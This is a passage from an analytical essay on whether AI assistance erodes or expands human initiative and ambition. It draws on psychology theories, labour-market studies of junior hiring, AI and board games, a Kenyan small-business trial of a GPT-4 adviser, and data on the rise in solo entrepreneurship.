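| Hanna's situation (invented figures) | What she does | Chance of success if she does it | Chance if she doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any game, no AI | Works hard | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
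| Any game, with AI | Types a request | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Any game, after the request | Works hard as well | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| The exact game she imagined, after the request | Works hard as well | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The assistant gives Hanna far more control over whether she gets a game, so by the original definition she is the opposite of helpless. But working hard now adds 2 points instead of 10, so she may reasonably learn that asking works and that effort hardly matters. If she wants the particular game she has imagined, though, effort matters more than ever. As AI improves, a single request will meet more of her goals, and she will need more demanding goals to learn that effort matters.

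Learned helplessness is a poor description of most dependence on AI. A helpless person should stop asking for help as well as stop trying, but people who depend heavily on AI seem to keep asking. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, participants linked it with fading ability and loss of confidence. Those who had watched someone else become dependent described a person who consulted a chatbot on every question, even mid-conversation. Such people have given up on doing things alone, but they still expect to get what they want.

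### Learning that effort pays

Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness may fit better, because it is about effort itself. As *Training Willpower* explains, when hard work regularly leads to rewards, the feeling of effort becomes a sign that a reward is coming. People then find effort more worthwhile, including on other tasks. *The pleasure of effort* describes early studies in which rats and children rewarded for a hard task later worked harder and persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one. In newer experiments, researchers based rewards for memory tasks on signs of effort in the heart and blood vessels instead of on performance. This also made people more willing to exert effort afterwards.

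On this theory, an assistant that gives good results for a one-line request would teach people that easy work brings rewards, even if they feel entirely in control. An assistant could also teach the opposite. If Hanna spends three evenings with it and finally gets the tunnels working, her effort has led to a reward she probably couldn't have reached alone.

The comparison between hard and easy tasks does not by itself show whether rewards for hard work raised persistence or rewards for easy work lowered it, and the case against AI depends on the second. It may also be difficult to make effort more attractive. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, two months of strenuous exercise did not reliably change how students valued physical effort or how much they chose to exert in a different task. *Breaking Procrastination Down* found that feedback on small steps made effort feel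 more rewarding, but people did not report working any harder. Two months of easy answers from AI may likewise do little to make people like effort less, although nobody has shown that the two changes are equally difficult.

### Whose project is it?

Self-determination theory holds that people stay motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in charge of what they do. In *AIED's Unfinished Mission*, Lane (2026) applies this theory to students who can now have AI do almost any assignment. Lane warns that a tool can feel empowering while the student comes to see the tool, rather than herself, as the cause of what happens. Giving students a choice about whether to use AI does not solve this, because agency also requires the ability to make good decisions and carry them out. Yan and colleagues similarly think that students who hand over planning, monitoring and evaluation to AI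 may feel less in control and lose interest in the work for its own sake.

Self-determination theory and learned industriousness lead to different predictions about Hanna's studio. Suppose the assistant chooses which game she makes, and she works twelve hours a day to build it. If the game sells, learned industriousness predicts she will be more willing to work hard next time. Self-determination theory predicts she may lose interest, because she didn't choose the project. If she instead chooses the game herself and leaves most of the programming to the assistant, the predictions are reversed.

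Cassee and colleagues use self-determination theory to explain why some of their students found the work hollow. The students could not control their deadlines, and they felt the AI knew more than they did. One student who had become better at using AI reported asking it for less and "wanting to write more of the code by my own hands". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after hearing the students' accounts, so those accounts do not test the theory.

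Other evidence doesn't separate the two theories either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research on "over-reliers", who put in less effort when AI helped them make decisions and also felt they had less agency and choice. Either theory could explain this, because effort and the feelings of agency and choice all fell together.

Lane also expects some students to be more vulnerable to dependence than others. Those who want only the grade have a good reason to let AI do the assignment, while those who want to master the subject would be giving up the learning they want. A school could therefore encourage dependence through its assignments as much as through its choice of software.

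### What if AI supplies the missing control?

Defenders of AI can also use the research on helplessness. At eight, before she had an assistant, Hanna had almost no chance of making a good game, whether she worked at it or not. Her position then resembles that of the dogs with the useless panel more than anything in ordinary AI use does. With an assistant, what she does makes a difference. If passivity is the default and control has to be learned, an assistant that puts goals within reach could teach it.

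Early experience of control can also protect animals for a long time. Dogs that practised escaping ten times before they received inescapable shocks did not become helpless. Male rats that could control shocks in adolescence were still protected as adults, 56 days later. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat. A child who discovers she can make a fox dig might be more likely to keep trying when something unrelated goes wrong.

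Even very heavy help can restore initiative. Maier and Seligman describe three dogs that had become chronically helpless. Experimenters removed the barrier from the box and dragged the dogs across on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to cross without help after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, respectively, and they continued to escape when the barrier was put back. Encouragement is probably not enough. In an experiment that Abramson and colleagues cite, real success restored people's performance after failure, but remembering past successes did not.

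This reply is weak because getting the result may not be enough. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex still controlled the shocks but gained no protection. Neither did female rats that turned the wheel out of habit. By analogy, Hanna could get dozens of games by typing requests and learn almost nothing about what she can do. The analogy is loose, since a rat escaping shocks is very different from a child making games, but it supports Bandura's view that success builds confidence when people credit it to themselves.

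### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that different people will lose initiative, and that different things will restore it.

| Explanation | Who should lose initiative | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | People who get bad results whatever they do; they should also stop asking AI | Real success that depends on their own actions |
| Learned industriousness | People who get good results for little effort, even if they chose the goal | Rewards that follow hard work |
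| Self-determination theory | People who feel that someone or something else is directing the work, even if they work hard | More say over the goal and the method |
| Shifted expectations about time | People used to instant answers; working alone should feel slow, though they may still believe they can do it | A period without AI |

A single large experiment could test most of these predictions. Researchers could have adults make small games with AI for several weeks, randomly varying how much work the assistant left to participants and whether they or the assistant chose the game, while keeping the finished games about equally good. Another group would use an assistant that ignored their corrections. A week after taking the AI away, the researchers would offer everyone an unfamiliar task in a different field and record how hard a version they chose and how long they kept at it.

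If learned industriousness is right, the people who did more of the work should persist longer, regardless of who chose the game. If self-determination theory is right, who chose the game should matter more. The original helplessness theory predicts trouble mainly for the group whose corrections had no effect. The week's delay matters because dogs given only one session of inescapable shocks recovered within 48 hours, while dogs given several were still helpless a week later.

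The experiment would also need a group that attempted the same games without AI, and the games would have to be hard enough that most of this group failed. If working with AI gives people the experience of control, those who worked hard with an assistant and succeeded should persist longer on the new task than those who worked alone and failed. If they give up just as quickly, their success with AI has not taught them that they can succeed without it.

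## The case that ambition depends on what society still rewards

Even if success with AI teaches people that they can succeed, they may still stop trying, because in Bandura's theory people also need to expect that success will bring them something they want. Some writers think this expectation will matter more than anything an assistant does to a person's confidence. On their view, it makes little difference whether AI leaves Hanna confident or timid at eight if nobody needs what she can make at 40.

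L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, made this argument about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do. He assumed that such AI, which he called "labour-replacing AI", would eventually do nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people, leaving human labour with almost no market value. The important resource would then be capital, meaning factories, data centres, software and the money to buy them. His main worry was that people who start without money would lose the ability to change anything. He was less worried about poverty, since a very rich society could give everyone a comfortable income.

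They have that ability now because money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. L Rudolf L gives the example of the Wright brothers, whom Zuckerberg also cites. They funded their work with earnings from a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded flying project. Talented people are rare, and rich people often can't identify them. The most talented also tend to prefer their own projects to a job offer. AI would remove all these difficulties. Anyone with enough computing power could run many copies of the best AI researcher, and the copies would work on whatever the owner wanted.

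### Four routes that might close

Business is the most important route for ambitious young people today, and L Rudolf L agrees that current AI has made it easier. A small team can do more without hiring, and a founder can work in a field she never trained in. But he thinks investors may eventually fund hundreds of companies run entirely by AI instead of backing human founders. Hanna's studio would then have to compete with those companies. Human founders would keep a role if AI remained a tool that needed someone to direct it, which he considers possible but unlikely.

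L Rudolf L expected human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. He was less sure about intellectual life. Thinkers such as John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek became influential by offering ways of seeing society, which can't be judged on technical correctness alone. He suspected that their ideas had so much power partly because genius was rare, and that no human thinker would stand out among a flood of ideologies written by AI.

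Politics may be the route for ambition that AI changes least, because most voters probably want a human in office and politicians write the rules about what AI may do. Cheap AI could also help a candidate without rich backers, unless the expensive AI is much better. This exception is a problem for the argument, because people who keep control of government can reopen other routes, for example by reserving certain jobs or prizes for humans.

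In L Rudolf L's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but most people can compete for standing only among those they know. Anyone powerful owes their position to what they or their family did before AI took over.

None of this implies that people will become less ambitious soon. L Rudolf L urges his readers to attempt something ambitious now, since it may be their last chance. A boom in new businesses would therefore be equally consistent with his argument and the hopeful view. The two views differ on what happens over the following decades, and a child who is eight in 2026 will not turn 40 until 2058.

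### Why institutions might stop investing in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reworked the essay and added a reason why schools and employers might lose interest in people. They compare AI to oil. Governments funded by oil don't depend on productive citizens and often do less for them than governments funded by taxes. States and companies that earn their money from AI would have a similar incentive to spend less on educating children, because it would bring them no return.

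Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior workers first. A large firm starts by hiring fewer of them, because this saves money without layoffs. As AI improves, the firm stops hiring juniors altogether, then dismisses those it has, and later replaces their managers. A few firms might end up with no human staff, though Drago and Laine say this is the most speculative part of their account. They also list factors that could slow the replacement of workers, including regulation, unions and work that depends on prestige or personal relationships.

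*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because nobody can run an economy or an army without human work. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike achieves little when the employer has a good replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control of its institutions this way without any AI seizing power.

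One part of their account could affect teenagers long before then. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying to develop skills that they think AI will soon have. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. Suppose Hanna, who is 17, is considering a training course that would cost her $120,000 in fees and lost earnings and raise her pay by $10,000 a year (the numbers are invented). Over 35 years of work, she would earn an extra $350,000. If she expects AI to take over the job ten years after she qualifies, the extra pay would total only $100,000, which is less than the course costs, so she would be sensible not to start. A teacher might think she lacks persistence, even though she is confident she could finish the course. If her forecast is wrong, she will have given up a good career.

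Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all push society towards disaster, and that none of them involves people noticing the danger and organising against it. He also points out that beliefs about the future can change it, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Forecasts about AI might lead students to abandon skills that would have stayed valuable, or lead voters to protect the jobs in which people learn those skills.

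### Would taxes or new inventions be enough?

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives eight reasons to doubt that today's inequalities would become permanent. Alexander considers government action "pretty likely". Voters who tolerate rich people now, because the economy depends on investment, may feel differently about immortal billionaires who do nothing. Taxes could make large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. If a fortune grew by 2 percent a year and the economy by 5 percent, the fortune's size relative to the economy would halve in about 24 years.

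Several of Alexander's other reasons involve science fiction, as he admits. Rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children, or settle other planets and compete to attract residents. In one of his scenarios, investments grow a thousandfold in a year, so someone who saved $25,000 of a basic income would have $25 million a year later. People born centuries afterwards would start too far behind the earliest savers to catch up.

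Most of these replies are about who has the money. L Rudolf L later added a note complaining that many readers thought his main subject was inequality, when he was more concerned with human agency and the possibility of social change. Even in a perfectly equal society, Hanna might have nothing to do that mattered to anyone beyond her friends. Alexander's point about democracy is the better reply, because citizens who can still tax billionaires can also change other things, so political ambition can still achieve something.

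Zuckerberg answers that people will invent new things to do faster than AI automates the old ones. This happened with earlier technologies, but each of them replaced a limited range of tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also take over the new tasks as they appear. Zuckerberg's prediction will therefore hold only if many of the new tasks are ones that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do.

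### Are beginners already losing their jobs?

If Drago and Laine are right about the order of events, the first sign should be a fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a fall in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025.

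Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, as Drago and Laine predicted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where users mainly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mainly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The difference resembles the one between Hanna's one-line requests and her tinkering, except that here the employer chooses how the AI is used.

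Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, and they were responding to the first version of the payroll study. They found that job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel, which one would not expect if AI were replacing only juniors.

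They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every other age group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that interest rates explain the gap. It kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changed the result. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start younger and an employer's need for new 22-year-olds is less unusual. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar falls in hiring of young people for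 exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. In one analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, this relative fall halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and could have been due to chance. AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. Or graduates may be struggling for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

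Graduates have not become more likely to be out of work altogether. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national survey to study Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August, when new graduates are searching for work and unemployment is always highest. Their unemployment rate in summer 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

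The two findings can both be true. In the payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Many young people seem to be finding work, but less often in the occupations where AI is strongest. The unemployment rate doesn't measure how many of them wanted to be programmers. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineering graduate who estimated that she had applied for about 450 data analyst and similar jobs. She had about 19 interviews and no offers. If she takes a warehouse job, she will count as employed, but her ambition will have shrunk for reasons unrelated to her persistence.

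### Who will pay to train a beginner?

A junior job also teaches people the work that senior staff do. In 2025, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo proposed a model of how AI could end this training. A beginner usually can't afford to buy expert training, so she gets it by doing routine work for less than the work is worth. If AI does that work, she has nothing to offer in exchange for the training.

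Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hanna at 22 joins a studio where her routine work is worth $50,000 a year. She needs $30,000 to live on, and teaching her takes up $15,000 of a senior colleague's time, so the studio gains $5,000. If AI cuts the value of her routine work to $20,000, the studio loses $25,000 a year by employing her. Once trained, she can take her skills to another employer, so the studio can't count on recovering the money, and each studio would prefer that someone else do the training.

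The key assumption is that beginners can't pay any other way. If Hanna could borrow $25,000 a year, the studio could pay her $5,000 and break even. The loan might even be a good investment, since AI can raise a trained person's productivity and later earnings. Parents with savings could cover the cost without a loan. This would keep some apprenticeships going but make them depend on family wealth, which Bell and colleagues found already affects who becomes an inventor.

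*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, describes a different loss, that of shared knowledge. In the paper's model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work hard on their own problems also add a little to general knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI makes this effort less worthwhile. Each person may decide better today, but general knowledge stops growing, and it can eventually collapse if the advice is good enough and people cut back their effort enough.

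Acemoglu and colleagues reach their conclusion by assuming that shared knowledge comes from human effort. A junior doctor who puzzles over an odd case and tells her colleagues about it fits their model well. But AI can now produce new general knowledge too, especially in mathematics, and this could make up for some or all of what people stop contributing. It would not give the junior doctor the experience of working through the case herself. So AI could prevent the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe and still leave fewer people who know how to do difficult work.

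### Go, chess and mathematics

Go players were among the first professionals to lose the top position in their field to AI. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Still, his explanation is close to the one this view predicts, since he did not doubt his ability but being the best human no longer meant enough to him.

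Other Go professionals got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook humans. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be good. In a separate study of the same period, Choi, Kang and colleagues found that young players improved more than older ones.

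These results don't contradict Lee. The researchers could rate only the moves of people who kept playing, and the overall standard of play can rise even as some professionals become discouraged. The improvement does show that those who keep playing don't necessarily become passive after losing to a machine, at least when they can study its moves and still compete against other people.

Chess players have faced superior machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players. Still, millions of people have taken up a game in which they will never be the best. Gukesh Dommaraju, born nine years after Kasparov's defeat, became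 world champion in December 2024 at 18, in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund.

Machines play chess better than any person, but people still win the prizes because tournaments exclude machines and spectators want to watch people. L Rudolf L asks why anyone would care what a human does once AI does it better, unless they know that person. But chess fans follow strangers who play worse than a free program. He could reply that chess was always a contest between people, while most work is valuable for what it produces. Customers who only want a good game have little reason to prefer one from Hanna's studio to one made entirely by AI. If they follow her work because she made it, she is closer to Gukesh's position, but this kind of fame can support only a few people, as in chess.

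Mathematics falls somewhere between the two. Mathematicians admire the person who solves a famous problem, but they also want the result, and no rule bars machines from finding it. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that mathematicians are really after understanding, and that solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

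The distinction matters to a student choosing what to do with her twenties. If universities hire whoever solves a problem first, she has little reason to spend five years on one that AI may solve in a week, but those years could still lead to a career if universities hire people who understand a subject deeply and can explain it to others. Mathematicians control much of what gets rewarded, since they award the prizes, edit the journals and choose whom to appoint. But the signatories had already won their medals, most of them before AI was a serious competitor. Their statement is an argument about what mathematics is for and doesn't show what young people will do.

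Mathematicians also don't control how many jobs there are. Governments and universities pay for those jobs, and some may be less willing to if AI supplies the proofs. Chess players need only an audience, and many would play without one, but a mathematician who needs ten years of training and a salary depends on someone still believing that human understanding is worth paying for.

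## Whether people attempt and achieve more with AI

People who can't find a junior job could still start something of their own. On the hopeful view, AI will help them do so, and people in general will take on more and larger projects and finish them. Most researchers measure only how much work a person gets done. If Hanna at 40 uses an assistant to answer twice as many emails for her employer, her output rises, but she has attempted nothing new. If her employer then tells her to design the company's website too, she is attempting more, but she is pursuing his goal rather than one of her own, such as opening the studio.

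### An AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

The most informative trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), gave AI to people who had already started a business. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. The owners ran cybercafés, poultry farms, food stalls and clothes shops. The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

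After three rounds of surveys in 2023, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive free, unlimited use of an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The owners used it through WhatsApp, which nearly 90 percent of Kenyans use. The researchers had instructed the assistant about local conditions so that it would suggest informal savings groups, not venture capital, to an owner who needed money. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners received a standard guide to running a small business as a placebo. Only one owner in either group later mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

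The researchers surveyed everyone four more times over the next two months and combined revenue and profit into a single score. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on that score. Afterwards, both groups reported monthly profits of about 26,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $160). The best estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16. Earlier experiments with AI on office tasks had found gains of up to about 0.4 SD.

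In a comparison planned in advance, Otis and colleagues split owners by whether their businesses were performing above or below the median before the trial. In the version published in *Management Science*, the assistant made the weaker half perform nearly 10 percent worse and may have made the stronger half perform over 15 percent better. The evidence for the harm is stronger than for the benefit, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

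### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

On average, owners received about two dozen suggestions each, and the stronger half acted on different ones from the weaker half. The stronger owners did not ask better questions. Both halves sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and a statistical model could not predict which half an owner belonged to from either the messages or the assistant's answers.

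When describing recent changes, 39 percent of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 51 percent of those with it. Stronger owners with the assistant described more unusual changes. One looked for other sources of power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

Discounts are easy to understand but can be ruinous. If a shopkeeper buys soap for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 percent discount halves her profit on each bar, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. A hairdresser with empty chairs and low running costs might benefit from the same advice. The assistant had only the information owners gave it, so they had to judge for themselves whether a suggestion suited their business.

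In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading advice. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what owners did, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. Weaker owners had less money, so they may have recognised the better ideas but been unable to pay for them. Discounts and advertising also cost money immediately but may bring in customers later, perhaps after the two months of surveys had ended.

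The assistant was also a 2023 model. A current one could review an owner's accounts and ask about her margins before suggesting discounts, which might prevent some of the harm, but she would still have to choose among suggestions that all sounded sensible.

About a fifth of the Kenyan owners' questions to the free assistant were about business opportunities and new ideas, yet Otis and colleagues found no detectable change in a survey measure of innovation within two months. The initiative course in Togo, by contrast, led owners to introduce more new products.

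### Startups that learned where to use AI

A later trial of 515 high-growth startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), had much better results. Koning had also worked on the Kenyan trial. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received access to leading AI models, credit to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices.

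Startups that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI and completed 12 percent more tasks than those that did not. They were also 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. One of them built a system that checks compliance and prices bids without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

Both groups had AI, so the trial shows what people gain from learning where to use it, but gives little evidence of how they would have done without it. Revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms. The participants were also founders of high-growth companies, who were already ambitious. Still, the trial supports one part of the hopeful view, because the founders did more without wanting more staff, and their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 percent.

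*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), by Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues at Google and the Network for Teaching Entrepreneurship, reports a randomized trial with younger people at the network's summer programmes. Some students practised with simulated AI colleagues that challenged them in realistic business situations. Their business plans scored higher than those of students with standard AI tools. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and a good plan does not show that a student can build a business.

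### The boom in one-person businesses

Outside trials, many more people are launching products alone. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, counted about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and other digital products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and had roughly doubled by 2025. Over that period, solo launches grew almost 90 percent more than team launches. The shift was greatest for products that teams used to make, such as financial software. This is close to Zuckerberg's prediction that people would start businesses without hiring a team.

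The evidence that people keep going is weaker. Much of the growth came from products their makers did not update in the following year, and teams took a growing share of the highest rankings. An abandoned product could be a low-effort experiment that taught its maker the idea was bad, or it could be the adult equivalent of Hanna's one-line fox games.

AI may not explain the whole rise in solo launches. Kim and colleagues assume that solo and team launches would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. But technology companies laid off many workers in late 2022 and 2023, and some of those workers may have launched products while looking for a job. Many solo makers may therefore have been experienced programmers, not people making software for the first time.

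Chinese company records give more direct evidence about beginners. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) divided China into areas of about five square kilometres. Within each city, they compared areas where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with areas where nobody had. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than those without, or about 51,000 firms per quarter in total, which is 6 percent of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the entire increase. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell, which suggests that more founders were new to business.

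Areas with many patents in other fields had no comparable rise, so a general boom in inventive areas is an unlikely explanation. A boom in AI is harder to rule out. Investors and customers may have rushed to places known for AI, and founders may have responded to that funding and demand without getting much help from a chatbot. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so founders there had to get around the restrictions or use Chinese models released later.

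*Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that US applications to start one-person businesses have risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use a lot of AI. But changes in tax policy also pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, so some of the increase came from people who were already selling rather than attempting something new.

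Business applications have usually been a good guide to how many businesses later open (Richmond Fed, 2026). But the Census Bureau projected that applications from December 2025 would lead to 30,438 new businesses with employees within a year, and that those from June 2026 would lead to slightly fewer, 29,741. These projections are weaker evidence against the view that AI helps people start businesses than they seem, because they would not include founders who use AI instead of hiring staff.

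Some people start businesses because they have no better option. Small (2026), in *Solopreneurship Is Set to Hit a Record High in 2026*, cites LinkedIn figures in which 47 percent of people said AI made them more likely to start a business. Small writes that AI feels like an advantage to some and a warning to others to take control before the job market changes again. The official figures don't distinguish between a graduate who registers a company after 450 failed job applications and one who has wanted her own company since childhood.

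### Product managers who write code

Employees with AI are also doing work they never trained for. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, observing work two days a week, following internal messages and conducting more than 40 interviews. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they report that product managers and designers began writing code and researchers took on engineering tasks. People throughout the company attempted work they would previously have outsourced, put off or avoided. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

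This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view, since people tried new things on their own initiative and many enjoyed it. But their engineering colleagues spent more time checking AI-assisted code, coaching the people who produced it and finishing work others had left incomplete. Employees also sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and in the evening, and kept several tasks going at once. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

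In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described how voluntary effort can become compulsory: people who can do more produce more, others come to expect it, and "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Ye and Ranganathan studied one company whose employees had adopted AI enthusiastically, and they had no comparison group. Their account shows how jobs can expand but doesn't establish how often this happens.

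*2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a report by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent and time on chat and messaging by 145 percent, and time did not fall in any category of work. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, gives the smallest increase as 27 percent.

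AI is unlikely to have caused increases this large. If every part of an eight-hour day took at least 27 percent longer, the day would last more than ten hours. Yet in ActivTrak's full dataset, the average workday became nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53 to 80 percent. The increases may have occurred because the people who took up AI were new to their jobs or newly promoted, or because the software began recording more of what they did, but it is impossible to tell without a comparison group.

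A second analysis, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), did include people who don't use AI. It covered 9,140 workers at 467 companies from April to September 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that AI users' workdays, including breaks, averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users. The article points out that people who already work long days may be more likely to adopt AI.

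### Is a longer list of tasks more agency?

Suppose a designer has wanted to build an app for years and finally does so with AI. She has gained agency because she can now act on her own goal. If her manager is impressed and asks every designer to write code, a colleague will attempt just as much without having chosen to. A researcher who counts new tasks would record the same gain for both.

One way to tell the difference is to ask who decides how to use the time AI saves. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes a poll of 1,068 American workers for the time-tracking company Hubstaff. Among AI users, 46 percent said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, while 26 percent put the time they saved into extra work. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) reports a survey for the video-call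 company Zoom in which most workers who saved time left their desks, for example to run errands or exercise. Both companies sell products to employers, and neither poll is strong evidence. But if the Zoom results are right, the workers who left their desks may have gained more agency than the busiest employees in the Berkeley study, although they produced no more than before.

Work that an employer demands can still increase agency later. A product manager who reluctantly learns to fix code could use that skill in a project of her own, provided she is learning and not just passing requests to the assistant. Some employees may also have time for something ambitious, if someone asks them or they think of it themselves. By ActivTrak's own measures, nearly a quarter of employees seemed to have capacity that their employers weren't using, and the share at risk of burnout fell by 22 percent in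 2025, to 5 percent.

### Who gains, and whether anyone measures ambition

The Kenyan result surprised researchers because less skilled workers had gained most in earlier AI experiments. In those experiments, the researchers or an employer set the task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to work on. AI may therefore narrow the gap between more and less skilled people when their tasks are assigned, and widen it when they choose their own. If so, studies of office tasks will make AI look better for struggling people's agency than it is.

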